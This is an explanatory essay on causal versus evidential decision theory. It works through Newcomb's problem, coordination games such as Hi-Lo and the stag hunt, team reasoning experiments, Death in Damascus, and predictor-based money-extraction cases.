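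Let Δ be the increase in the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing when the legislator has everyone follow CDT instead of EDT. Let *x* be the sum in the transparent box and *z* the sum that may be in the closed one. Sjölander assumes that the predictor is accurate enough for followers of EDT to take one box. Followers of CDT take both, so they always gain *x*, but they lose *z* × Δ on average because the predictor fills fewer of their boxes. CDT therefore earns more when

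$$\Delta < \frac{x}{z}$$

With the usual sums of $1,000 and $1,000,000, *x*/*z* is 0.001. If the legislator's decision completely determines the prediction, Δ is 1, and followers of EDT get $1,000,000 while followers of CDT get $1,000. If choosing CDT over EDT raises the probability of a two-boxing forecast only from 45 to 55 per cent, followers of EDT average $550,000 and followers of CDT average $451,000. If the decision makes no difference to the prediction, followers of CDT get $1,000 more.

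We can't tell from the predictor's track record which of these is the case. Suppose she bases her forecasts on age, sex and education, and these happen to be strongly correlated with the theory people follow. She may have been right about nearly everyone so far. But if the legislator then converts people to EDT without changing those traits, the predictor will make the same forecasts as before, and the converts will just lose $1,000 each. If she instead uses brain activity or body language, which a change of theory could alter, her forecasts may change too.

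The same test applies to copies. Suppose each copy gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If an agent is converted from CDT to EDT before it is copied, both copies cooperate and each gets 2 instead of 1. If only one copy is converted afterwards, it cooperates while the other still defects, and its payoff falls from 1 to 0. Cooperation therefore gives better results only when both copies are converted.

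A causal theorist can accept all these figures. The legislator is asking what would happen if people followed a different theory. That is a causal question, and a causal theorist could answer it by recommending that schools teach EDT. She would still say that a pupil in front of the boxes gains $1,000 by taking both.

### Acts, dispositions and policies

If the act is what matters, the causal theorist has a good case, and the wealth of agents who had other options doesn't weaken it.

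The verdict changes if one judges dispositions rather than acts. It is better to be disposed to cooperate if one's copies will share the disposition, and to take one box if the predictor can detect the disposition. Causal theorists can agree, since the disposition has good effects in these cases. Those who judge policies also hold that an agent should now follow the plan that would have been best to adopt in advance.

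The argument from results depends on its fourth premise, that a choice is rational if it comes from a good way of choosing. Causal theorists reject this premise because a good way of choosing can produce an irrational choice, just as a belief about Paris can be profitable but false. Their critics find it strange to advise someone to become a cooperator and then call her irrational for cooperating. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an agent who can take one box without binding herself beforehand has no need to treat the disposition and the act separately. A causal theorist will answer that being able to carry out a plan isn't a reason to do so once its benefits no longer depend on the act.

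## Why can copies miss the best outcome when their interests agree?

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, each copy wants to defect while the other cooperates, so their interests partly conflict. CDT does better when two copies want exactly the same outcome, but it still doesn't guarantee that they get it.

### The Hi-Lo game

The simplest example is a game that the economist Thomas Schelling described in 1960 and Michael Bacharach later named Hi-Lo. Two players who cannot communicate each choose High or Low. They get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ.

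| | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Rational Coordination Without Beliefs* (Colombo and Guala, 2021) gives a domestic example. On the way home from work, Ann and Bob have to fetch their children from nursery and buy food for dinner. Ann works nearer the shop and Bob nearer the nursery, but Ann has left her phone at the office, so they can't discuss who does what. The best plan is for Ann to shop and Bob to fetch the children, though the reverse would also work, less conveniently. If they both go to the same place, they come home without dinner or without the children.

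An agent who follows CDT chooses High, the obvious answer to most people, only if she thinks the other player is likely enough to choose it too. Let *p* be her probability that the other player chooses High. High is then worth 2*p* and Low is worth 1 − *p*, so she prefers High only when *p* is above 1/3. Her choice depends on *p*, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, where *p* dropped out of the comparison.

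Suppose two copies each put the probability *p* that the other will choose High at 0.2. High then has an expected value of 0.4 for each copy and Low has 0.8, so both choose Low and get 1. Each correctly expected the other to choose Low, and neither has reason to regret her choice, because she would have got nothing by switching to High alone. A bigger prize for High lowers the threshold but doesn't remove it. If matching on High were worth 99 to each, the copies would still choose Low whenever *p* was below 1 per cent.

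Both choosing High is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both choosing Low. Game theorists call the problem of determining which equilibrium rational players will reach "equilibrium selection". The High outcome is payoff-dominant, meaning every player gets more in it than in any other outcome. That doesn't make High the dominant act, since Low is the better reply to a player who chooses Low. Nothing in CDT favours an equilibrium for being payoff-dominant. Thinking harder about the other player doesn't help either. She should choose High if she expects him to, and he should choose it if he expects her to, but this gives neither of them a reason to expect High in the first place.

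A CDT agent can still end up choosing Low when she knows that the other player is her exact copy. If the two are certain to act alike, her probability that the copy will choose High must equal her probability that she will choose it herself. If she strongly suspects that she will choose Low, she therefore has a reason to choose Low, and the reason gets stronger as she becomes surer. If she leans far enough towards High, she is led to High in the same way. Either choice is rational under CDT once she is sure she will make it. An agent who follows EDT chooses High, because she expects 2 given that she chooses High and only 1 given that she chooses Low. Causal theorists reject this comparison, as they do in the prisoner's dilemma.

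So copies that follow CDT can reach the best outcome but are not guaranteed to, even when they are certain to act alike. This is a weaker objection to CDT than the one from the prisoner's dilemma, where CDT rules out the better outcome.

### The stag hunt

The problem is worse when the better outcome is also the riskier one. The standard example is the stag hunt, which *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) traces to a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Suppose catching the stag is worth 3 to each hunter and catching a hare is always worth 2.

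| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Hare | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

This game also has two equilibria in which the players act alike, and both players prefer the one in which they hunt the stag. If *p* is now the probability that the other player hunts the stag, hunting it too is worth 3*p*. An agent who follows CDT therefore hunts the stag only if *p* is above 2/3.

| *p* | High | Low | Stag | Hare |
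|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 2 |

The two games differ in the middle row, where an agent who thinks the other player equally likely to do either thing chooses High in Hi-Lo but hunts the hare in the stag hunt. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten call the safer equilibrium risk-dominant. In symmetrical games of this size, its act is the better reply to a player who is equally likely to do either. If every starting value of *p* were equally likely, copies would reach the best outcome two times in three in Hi-Lo but only one time in three in the stag hunt.

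Robert Aumann, another game theorist, studied a version with an even higher threshold. Two stag hunters get 9 each and a lone one gets nothing. A hare hunter gets 8 if the other goes for the stag and 7 if both chase hares. An agent who follows CDT then goes for the stag only if *p* is above 7/8.

Aumann used this version to argue that talking beforehand may not help. Even a player who intends to hunt a hare wants the other to hunt the stag, since she then gets 8 instead of 7. She would promise to hunt the stag whatever she intended, so the other player learns nothing from her promise. The argument depends on her small gain from misleading him. In the version where a hare is always worth 2, she gains nothing by lying, so he has more reason to believe her.

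### Are the beliefs at fault?

A causal theorist can reply that these agents' beliefs are at fault. A decision rule only identifies the best act given an agent's beliefs. High yields nothing if the other agent chooses Low, so an agent who firmly expects Low would be foolish to choose High. If she had no good grounds for expecting Low, she misjudged the evidence, and a rule for choosing acts isn't meant to correct that. Kim (2015), in *Solving the HI-LO Puzzle*, also defends classical decision theory against the challenge from this game.

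The reply works well for people. Gold and Colman report that virtually everyone chooses High in experiments, so a player facing a stranger has good evidence that *p* is far above 1/3, and CDT then recommends High. The reply is weaker for copies who have no such record. The agent's main evidence about her copy is her own reasoning, but she can't finish that reasoning without a value for *p*. If she settles on 0.2, she chooses Low, and so does her copy, as she expected. To call her belief a mistake, the causal theorist needs a principle that rules it out in advance.

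One candidate is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities when there is no evidence either way. With *p* at 1/2, High is worth 1 and Low is worth 1/2, so the agent chooses High. Gold and Colman call this argument fallacious because the other player can follow it too, and would then be certain to choose High, which contradicts the assumption that he is equally likely to choose either. This objection may not defeat the argument, since an agent who corrected *p* from 1/2 to 1 would have even more reason to choose High. But in the stag hunt, a *p* of 1/2 favours the hare and the same correction lowers *p* to 0, so the principle would lead copies to the worse equilibrium.

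Harsanyi and Selten proposed a more direct remedy in 1988, an axiom that rational players choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium whenever there is one. They regarded it as a stopgap, and Harsanyi gave it up in 1995 after Aumann's argument about promises convinced him. The axiom would supply the missing belief, but it doesn't follow from CDT, or from the players' knowledge that they are both rational.

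The causal theorist's reply therefore defends CDT as a rule for choosing given one's beliefs. But CDT alone doesn't determine what rational copies would do in these games without an account of what beliefs they should start with.

Caring about each other wouldn't help the players much. In Hi-Lo they always receive the same amount, so any weighted average of their two payoffs leaves the payoffs unchanged. In the stag hunt, if each hunter gives equal weight to both payoffs, a mismatch is worth 1 to each of them instead of 0 to the one who hunts the stag and 2 to the other. This lowers the threshold for hunting the stag from 2/3 to 1/3, but both chasing hares is still an equilibrium.

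### Team reasoning

Bacharach and the economist Robert Sugden proposed an alternative called team reasoning. Each player asks "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do, given what the other player will probably do?" She looks for the combination of acts that would be best for the group and then does her part in it.

In Hi-Lo, a team reasoner compares the four combinations of choices. Both choosing High is best for the pair, so she chooses High, and another team reasoner will do the same. Neither needs to start with a value for *p*, because each evaluates whole combinations rather than her own act against a fixed act of the other's. In the stag hunt, the same reasoning leads both to hunt the stag.

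Team reasoning can also lead to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier, the pair gets a total of 4 if both cooperate, 3 if only one defects, and 2 if both defect. If the team's goal is the highest total, its members should cooperate.

Bacharach and Sugden disagree about what a team reasoner should do when the other player might not be one. Bacharach assigns a probability to the other player being a team reasoner, and his team reasoner does whatever has the highest expected value for the team. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lone cooperator still raises the total from 2 to 3, so Bacharach's team reasoner cooperates even if she is sure that her partner will defect and leave her with nothing. Sugden's team reasoners do their part only if they have some assurance that the others will too, and only if everyone gains compared with what each could guarantee alone. In his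 later work, Sugden counts any such mutually beneficial convention as a possible solution, even if a better one exists. Both players choosing Low then qualifies, so his theory no longer singles out High.

### Do people reason as a team?

The popularity of High doesn't show that people reason in this way, because an agent who thinks that others choose at random will also choose High. Level-k theory builds on this idea. In its usual form, level-0 players choose at random, level-1 players choose the best reply to level 0, level-2 players choose the best reply to level 1, and so on. Everyone above level 0 chooses High. A level-1 player in effect follows CDT with *p* = 1/2. To tell level-k reasoning from team reasoning, experimenters need games in which the best reply to random choice differs from what is best for the team.

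Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal Points Revisited*, ran such a game with 44 participants in Amsterdam. Two players each picked a whole number from 1 to 10. If they picked the same number, each won that many units of money. Otherwise, each lost the larger of the two numbers. A team should pick 10, but against someone who picks at random, 10 loses 8 units on average, while the best choices, 2 and 3, lose 5.2. Sixty-four per cent of the participants picked 10, and only 7 per cent picked 2 or 3. Some may have picked 1 by mistake while trying to work out the best reply to random choice, but including those who picked 1 raises the 7 per cent only to 16.

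The participants also played with a partner whose number a computer picked at random. Only six of the 44 chose 10 in that version, so most of those who chose 10 in the ordinary game were not treating the other person's choice as random.

In a second experiment, Bardsley and Ule made the best number harder to find, hoping that players would begin to doubt each other's ability. In one version, matching on a prime number paid its full value and matching on any other number paid half, which made 7 the best choice for the team. In the hardest version, players had to work out which power of 9 equals 59,049. In each version, 46 to 50 per cent still chose the team's number, while 4 to 25 per cent chose as level-k theory predicts. Participants also played with a computer that always chose the team's number, and 26 of the 35 who changed their choice between the two conditions picked a lower number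 with the human partner, which suggests some caution. But team reasoning predicted choices much better than level-k theory overall, and the second experiment makes it unlikely that people picked 10 in the first one just because it stands out.

Other games give less clear results. Suppose two players are paid only if they pick the same one of three options. Matching on either of the first two pays each player 10, matching on the third pays each 9, and nothing distinguishes the two tens. If both players aim for a ten, they match only half the time and expect 5 each, so the team should settle on the nine. A level-1 player expects 10/3 from either ten and 3 from the nine, so she picks a ten. *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games* (Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden, 2017) describes two earlier experiments with such games. In Amsterdam large majorities picked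 the nine, but in Nottingham people picked all three options about equally often, which neither theory predicts.

Faillo and colleagues then tested eighteen games with three options, in which the third was always the best choice for a team. In some games the players' interests differed slightly, with payoffs such as 10 for one and 9 for the other. People were more likely to make the team's choice when it gave the two players more equal payoffs than the alternatives did. They were less likely to make it when each alternative, taken separately, was better for both players, as the tens are in the example. Faillo and colleagues conclude that no single theory is likely to explain how people coordinate.

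Thom, Afzal and Gold (2022), in *Testing team reasoning*, looked for a link between team reasoning and how close people feel to their partner. They asked 632 students to play similar games online and then choose a pair of overlapping circles to show how close they felt. Students who felt closer made more of the choices that suit a team, but the correlation was weak (0.18). The researchers also tried to make some players feel part of a group by matching them on nationality and politics and giving each pair a shared lottery, but this had no detectable effect on closeness or choices.

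In Thom and colleagues' second experiment, 220 people came to a laboratory with a friend and played either with that friend or with a stranger. Friends felt much closer than strangers did, but they coordinated no better. When the researchers grouped participants by their pattern of choices, 46.4 per cent of those playing with strangers fell into the team-reasoning group, compared with 20.6 per cent of those playing with friends. Friends seem to have relied more on guesses about what the other would do. These results count against the idea that people reason as a team whenever they feel close, though they don't rule out team reasoning among strangers.

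### Is it rational to join the team?

How people reason in the laboratory doesn't settle how they ought to reason. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that an individual can have good reason to join a team, since the team can bring about results she prefers to anything she could achieve by acting as an individual. Browne (2018), in *Why Should We Team Reason?*, answers that people can get the advantages of coordination without joining, and that they will often do better by reasoning as individuals. Browne also argues, more generally, that the conditions that would make team reasoning rational for a member make it unnecessary to become one.

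In Hi-Lo, an agent who is confident that the other player will reason as a team member expects him to choose High, and CDT already tells her to do the same. If she thinks he will probably choose Low, choosing High for the team will probably leave her with nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, she would do better to defect than to do her part for the team, however confident she is that the other player will do his.

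Colombo and Guala make the related objection that joining a team benefits a player only if the other player joins too, so the decision to join is another coordination problem with more than one equilibrium. Copies face the same problem. An agent who follows CDT and expects her copy to stay out and choose Low has no reason to join.

Gold and Colman, who favour team reasoning, argue that once a player thinks of herself as part of a team, it is rational for her to do her part, in the same sense that it is rational for an individual to pursue her own goals. But they doubt that anyone can show it is rational to think of oneself as part of a team. Means-end reasoning has to start from somebody's goals, so using it to decide whether to think this way already assumes whether the individual's goals or the team's should count. They think an argument for joining would have to come from morality. David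 Gauthier holds that rationality itself requires players to aim for outcomes that are good for everyone, but he admits that he has no argument for this.

Bacharach thinks it is a psychological fact about a player whether she sees a problem as "ours", while Sugden thinks it is a choice that rationality leaves open. Neither claims that rationality requires team reasoning. Their theory can therefore explain why two team reasoners both choose High, but it gives a committed individualist no reason to become a team reasoner.

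### Reasoning without beliefs

Colombo and Guala try to justify High without any change from "I" to "we". They call their proposal belief-less reasoning, and in Hi-Lo it runs as follows:

1. My goal is to maximize my payoff, and yours is to maximize your payoff.
2. The best way for us to achieve both goals is for each of us to choose High.
3. So I will choose High, and you will choose High.

The agent still wants only her own payoff, but her expectations are now a conclusion of her reasoning instead of a premise. Colombo and Guala defend this with the principle that one should use all the information relevant to a problem and ignore everything else. Two rational players in Hi-Lo cannot settle on a choice by thinking about each other's beliefs, so they should ignore those beliefs and look only at the payoffs. Another of their papers, *Coordination without meta-representation* (2021), presents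 evidence that people think about others' beliefs less often when coordinating than when competing.

A causal theorist will object to the step from the second line to the third, because the best combination consists of two acts and the agent can perform only one of them. Colombo and Guala acknowledge that there is a gap here under the standard theory, but they reply that the standard theory can't settle the matter because it is what's in dispute.

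Their principle is most plausible when the players have no evidence about each other. If an agent has watched a hundred people play and all of them chose Low, that record is clearly relevant, and ignoring it would probably lose her the 1 she could have had by choosing Low. Copies meeting for the first time have no such record, and reasoning without beliefs about the other player would lead both to choose High. The same reasoning recommends hunting stag in the stag hunt, where a mistake is worse because a lone stag hunter gives up a certain 2.

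Colombo and Guala don't offer the scheme as a replacement for ordinary strategic reasoning. They keep the usual argument for defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, since it doesn't depend on what the other player believes. The scheme also can't solve Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each wants the other to swerve. In each of the two equilibria they would choose between, one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and the players disagree about which equilibrium is best.

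## What happens when an agent must differ from its copy or its predictor?

In Hi-Lo and the stag hunt, copies do best by acting alike, and exact copies always do. In other games, players do better by acting differently from each other. An agent who follows CDT may then have no option she can settle on. Once she is sure of her choice, she expects her copy to make it too, and the other option looks better. The same happens when she faces a predictor who wants to match her.

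### A game for perfect duplicates

Schwarz (2008), in *A puzzle for causal decision theory*, imagines two players who are perfect duplicates, in duplicate surroundings, in a deterministic universe. They know all this. Each chooses option 1 or option 2.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Option 2 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The players have the same interests, but they can't reach either of the two best outcomes, because those require the duplicates to choose differently. They will get either 0 each or 1 each, so Option 2 seems right, and EDT recommends it. Schwarz finds this more intuitive than taking one box when the predictor is infallible. He would like CDT to give the same answer but isn't sure how it could.

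Suppose a player is certain that she will choose option 2, and so is certain that her duplicate will too. CDT holds the duplicate's choice fixed when she considers switching. Schwarz explains that changing her choice would take a small miracle in her brain, and there is no reason to suppose a second miracle in the duplicate's. If she chose option 1 instead, the two would differ and she would get 2 rather than 1, so she should prefer option 1. But if she is certain that she will choose option 1, she expects her duplicate to choose it too, and she would get 2 instead of 0 by switching to option 2.

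Let *p* be her probability that the duplicate chooses option 1, which must equal her probability that she will choose it herself. Option 1 is worth 2(1 − *p*) and option 2 is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*. When *p* is 1/3, both are worth 4/3. At any other value of *p*, one option is worth more under CDT, which gives her a reason to change her mind about what she will do.

Whether the copies get 4/3 depends on how they act on their indecision. If each picks option 1 with probability 1/3, the results are as follows.

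| How the copies choose | Both choose 1 | They differ | Both choose 2 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, independently | 1/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 4/3 |
| At random, with matching results | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Always option 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

No other policy that both copies could share does better than independent random choice. But a reader pointed out to Schwarz that in a deterministic universe the copies' coins always land the same way. The copies then average only 2/3, less than the 1 they would get by always choosing option 2.

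Schwarz later found that the philosopher Reed Richter had discussed the same puzzle in a series of papers in the mid-1980s. *Ah, sh, push it!* presents Richter's version, in which two people sit in separate rooms with a button each. If both push, each gets 10 euros, and if neither does, each loses 1,000. If exactly one pushes, each gets 100. Duplicates should obviously push. But under CDT, a player who is sure that her duplicate will push should not push. She is indifferent only when she thinks her duplicate is about 92.4 per cent likely to push, and each option then seems worth about 17 euros. If duplicates each pushed with that probability and always made the same choice, each would lose about 66 euros on average.

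Richter replied in the comments by asking what would happen if two clones played this game for a living and had both pushed a thousand times. He thought they could surely be confident of pushing again, and that a player who is confident of this and still pushes has given up CDT as her account of rational choice. Schwarz answered that someone who follows CDT can't be both confident and reflective here, because the surer she is of pushing, the better not pushing looks. He found this peculiar but not so bad, and was more troubled that a player at 92.4 per cent has no reason to prefer pushing, even though not pushing would cost her 1,000 euros. Kelley (1988), in *Reflections on deliberative coherence*, accepts Richter's solution to one version of the button problem but denies that it is a genuine counterexample to CDT.

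EDT also has trouble with the game if the other player is someone known to be ideally rational rather than a copy. If pushing is the only rational choice, the other player is certain to push, and both theories recommend that the agent not push. If not pushing is also rational, the other player may well not push, and the agent should push. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from the game itself. But EDT has a clear answer when the players are exact copies, while CDT doesn't.

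### Matching and mismatching pennies

The forum post *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* compares two simpler games in which an agent and her exact copy each pick heads or tails. In the matching game, each gets 1 if they pick the same side and nothing otherwise. In the mismatching game, each gets 1 only if they pick different sides. Exact copies always win the matching game, whatever decision theory they follow. They can't win the mismatching game by reasoning, because they reason identically and so pick the same side. If they flip coins to choose, they win half the time when the coins are independent and never when the coins always land alike.

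The two games differ only in their labels, since swapping one player's "heads" and "tails" turns the matching game into the mismatching game. Game theorists normally assume that the names of the options make no difference, but they do for copies, because copies pick the option with the same name. The post presents this as a problem for superrationality, Hofstadter's idea that players who reason alike should choose as if for everyone. No theory can make exact copies differ, so the problem isn't specific to CDT. Schwarz's game is worse for CDT because the copies could get 1 by both choosing option 2, and CDT doesn't reliably lead them to do that.

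One commenter recognized the two games from distributed computing, in which many processors run the same program. The processors have to produce the same output in an agreement problem and different outputs in a symmetry-breaking problem, such as choosing one processor as the leader. Identical processors can agree without contact if the program always gives the same answer, but they need some difference between them to break symmetry. For example, one processor may have two neighbours in the network while the others have one, or each may have its own source of random numbers.

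Communication can help exact copies choose differently if they also have independent coins. Without the coins, it doesn't help, because they send each other the same message. With them, each copy tosses its coin *n* times, writes the results as a binary number and sends the number to the other. The copy with the smaller number picks heads and the other picks tails. If the numbers are equal, each tosses once more and picks the result. They fail only if the numbers are equal and the last tosses match, which has a probability of 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. If *n* is 10, that is about one in 2,000.

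Putting different numbers on the players' doors would also let the copies choose differently. Both could follow the rule "pick heads if your number is 1 and tails if it is 2". But the post's author points out that copies who see different numbers needn't act alike in the prisoner's dilemma either. Both might follow the rule "cooperate if your number is 1 and defect if it is 2". The argument for cooperating with an exact copy assumed that the two acts must match, which is no longer guaranteed.

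Shared signals of this kind are the basis of correlated equilibrium. A device picks a combination of acts at random and shows each player only her own act. The arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from her assigned act while the others follow theirs. The usual example is a traffic light, which also solves Chicken fairly because each driver gets to go straight half the time.

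Suppose a device in Schwarz's game picks one player at random, tells that player to choose option 1, and tells the other to choose option 2. If both players obey, each gets 2. A player who disobeys while the other obeys gets 1 if she was told to choose option 1 and 0 if she was told to choose option 2. An agent who follows CDT will therefore obey if she expects the other player to. But the device has to send the two players different instructions, and duplicates in duplicate surroundings would receive the same one.

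### Death in Damascus

A predictor who wants to match the agent causes the same instability as a copy. The classic case is Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper introduced to the debate. In the version in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017), Death tells the agent that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay in Damascus or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Yesterday he predicted which city she would be in, and he must go there whatever happens. She knows he is a perfect predictor. She values her life at $1,000 and will die if they are in the same city.

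| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | $0 | $1,000 |
| Flee | $999 | −$1 |

If she is sure she will stay, she is sure that Death will be in Damascus, so fleeing looks better, and if she is sure she will flee, staying looks better. Let *p* be the probability that she stays, which is also the probability that Death is in Damascus. Staying is worth 1,000(1 − *p*) and fleeing is worth 1,000*p* − 1. The two are equal when *p* is 0.5005, so in equilibrium she thinks it 50.05 per cent likely that she will stay.

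In equilibrium, CDT values each option at $499.50, although the agent knows that she will die whichever she chooses. Soares and Levinstein suppose that she decides by a kind of mental coin toss weighted by the equilibrium odds. Death can foresee the result, so she always dies, and almost half the time she has also wasted a dollar on fleeing. Their proposal, functional decision theory, recommends staying, which at least saves the dollar.

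The philosopher Arif Ahmed added a way to escape. Fleeing is now free, but a man offers to sell the agent a truly random coin for $1. Death can predict whether she will buy it but not how it will land. Without the coin she is certain to die, and with it she has a one-in-two chance of living. Yet under CDT she should not buy it. By the causal calculation, letting the coin decide is worth the $500 average of staying and fleeing minus the $1 price, or $499, wherever Death is. At least one of staying and fleeing must be worth $500 or more by the same calculation, so that option beats buying the coin.

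A causal theorist can correctly say that one of the two cities is already safe and that she can go there for nothing, but she also knows that she won't go there unless she uses the coin. Soares and Levinstein find it hard to believe that even staunch defenders of CDT would refuse the coin, though they allow that another version of the theory might recommend buying it.

### An offer that loses money

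*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) shows how a seller can use this instability to take money from an agent who follows CDT. He offers her two closed boxes at $1 each, and she may buy one or neither. Yesterday he put $3 in each box that he predicted she wouldn't buy. Both believe his prediction is right with probability 0.75. For now, she has no way to make a random choice that he can't predict.

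Let *n* be her probability that he predicted she would buy nothing, *a* that he predicted box 1, and *b* that he predicted box 2. Box 1 contains money with probability *n* + *b*, and box 2 with probability *n* + *a*. Since *n*, *a* and *b* add up to 1, these two probabilities add up to 1 + *n*. At least one box is therefore at least 50 per cent likely to contain money. Buying that box has an expected value of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so CDT recommends buying a box.

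But whichever box she buys has only a 25 per cent chance of containing money, so her average return is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. She agrees with this figure as soon as she has paid. An agent who follows EDT calculates this beforehand and buys nothing.

Three times out of four, the buyer picks the worst of her three options, so the causal theorist can't give the usual reply that the agent had poor options and chose the best of them. If the seller correctly predicted that she would buy box 1, she loses $1 by buying it, when she could have kept her money by buying nothing or gained $2 by buying box 2. A causal theorist can still reply that somebody who declines has probably turned down two full boxes. But that person keeps her money, and sellers have a reason to look for customers who follow CDT.

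The seller doesn't need to be very good at predicting. Suppose he is right only 55 per cent of the time and puts $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer then expects to gain at least 5 cents, but she loses 5.5 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer think most people are predictable enough for this. They mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61 per cent more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

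They then add a step that turns the average loss into a certain one. On Monday, the seller lets the agent pay $0.20 to avoid being offered the boxes on Tuesday. He has already made his prediction, and she can't bind herself to refuse the boxes. She knows that on Tuesday she will follow CDT and buy one, at an expected loss of $0.25. So she pays the $0.20, although she could have refused both offers and lost nothing. This is a Dutch book, a set of deals that guarantees a loss.

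An agent who follows CDT also changes her view over time in Newcomb's problem. She would pay to bind herself to taking one box before the predictor examines her, but afterwards she takes both. She has a good explanation for this change, because her commitment can influence what goes into the closed box only before the examination. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that her influence doesn't change in this way between Monday and Tuesday. Her view of the purchase changes only because she tries to predict it as a future choice on Monday and faces it as a present choice on Tuesday.

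### Deliberating until beliefs settle

The main defence of CDT in these cases is that the agent decides too early. Joyce (2011), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, compares her to a blackjack player who asks for another card without looking at one of the cards she already has. He argues that an agent should act on her expected utilities only when her beliefs reflect all the freely available evidence about what her acts would cause, including her own inclinations. If she notices that she is inclined to flee to Aleppo, for example, she should think it more likely that Death will be there.

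Brian Skyrms had already modelled this kind of deliberation as a series of rounds. In each round, the agent calculates the expected utility of each act from her current beliefs. She becomes more confident that she will perform the acts that look better than average and less confident about the others, and she adjusts her beliefs about the world to match. She stops when another round would change nothing. One rule that Joyce describes assigns the worst possible outcome a utility of zero, then multiplies the probability of each act by its expected utility and divides by the average expected utility. Under this rule, an agent who starts 90 per cent sure that she will stay in Damascus is about 50.25 per cent sure after one round and about 50.05 per cent sure after two.

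Joyce uses this model to answer a counterexample by Andy Egan. An agent is deciding whether to shoot a tyrant. Killing him is worth 10, missing him −30, and not shooting 0. One person in five has a brain lesion that makes people more willing to shoot but also makes them miss, while people without it always hit. The agent initially thinks she has a 20 per cent chance of having the lesion, so shooting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. Egan takes CDT to imply that she should shoot, which many people find clearly wrong. But once she finds herself inclined to shoot, she should think it more likely that she has the lesion. Her beliefs settle when that probability reaches 25 per cent, and shooting is then worth 0, the same as not shooting.

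This is a good reply to the charge that CDT requires her to shoot on the basis of her first calculation, but CDT still permits her to shoot. Joyce accepts this, and says she may choose either act, or toss a coin, even though she knows she will regret whatever she does. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, wants to rule out foreseeable regret. He proposes that decision theory should specify how confident an agent should be, at the end of her deliberation, that she will perform each act. It would then no longer specify which acts are rational, and he admits this is odd. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that in many cases this proposal depends on an incorrect calculation of expected utility, and tentatively sides with Joyce.

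Arntzenius adds the requirement that, if there are several equilibria, an ideally rational agent will be in one with the highest utility. This would also lead copies to choose High in Hi-Lo. In Skyrms's model, however, an agent can end up in a worse equilibrium, as *Back to ratificationism?* points out.

Deliberation doesn't help much against Death. In equilibrium, the agent values staying and fleeing equally, so she still has no reason to pay for the random coin. Deliberation doesn't help Schwarz's duplicates either, since they may choose option 1 and get nothing.

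Deliberating about the seller's two boxes leaves the agent evenly divided between them. Schwarz's *More troublesome sequential choices*, a 2021 reply to Oesterheld and Conitzer, argues that she should stay undecided if the seller can't predict how her indecision will end. The box she ends up taking is then at least 50 per cent likely to contain money, so she gains at least $0.50 on average, while a follower of EDT gains nothing. She also has no reason to pay the $0.20 on Monday.

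If the seller can predict how the agent's indecision will end, she loses money by remaining undecided, and Schwarz finds no stable state for her to be in. In *Decision problems without equilibria*, he says he isn't sure what to make of such cases. He thinks buying nothing is intuitively better than buying a box, but he can also understand the view that rationality neither permits nor forbids any of the options. On Joyce's account, she seems free to buy either box, since each looks better to her than buying nothing, but she would still lose $0.25 on average.

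Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that an agent can't always be unpredictable. If she is a deterministic program and the seller has her source code, he can work out exactly what she will do, including how she breaks ties. Even a truly random coin may not help, because the seller might watch her and empty both boxes if he sees her toss it. Tossing the coin to pick a box would then cause her to lose $1, so under CDT she should choose without it, which makes her predictable again.

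Sometimes CDT gives a stable recommendation and the agent still does badly. Soares and Levinstein describe a version of the Damascus case in which the agent can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If she dies on Olympus, she gets to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her, so she comes out $500 ahead. If she climbs and Death is elsewhere, she survives but is $1 worse off overall. Since Death predicts her perfectly, she would get $500 on Olympus and nothing in either city. But wherever Death is, going to either city is better for her than climbing, so CDT rules out Olympus however long she deliberates. Someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem may not be troubled by this, because the same dominance argument supports taking both boxes.

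Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* describes another case of this kind. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle. A reliable predictor has foreseen which box she will end up with. He left that box empty, put $100 in the one after it, and put a debt of $100 in the one before it. Suppose she has taken box A. If she expects to swap it for B, she should think A contains the debt and B is empty. If she expects to keep it, she should think A is empty and B contains $100. Either way, the next box is worth $100 more than hers, so CDT tells her to pay the $60. If the predictor is infallible, she ends up with an empty box and loses $60, whereas an agent who follows EDT keeps her first box and loses nothing.

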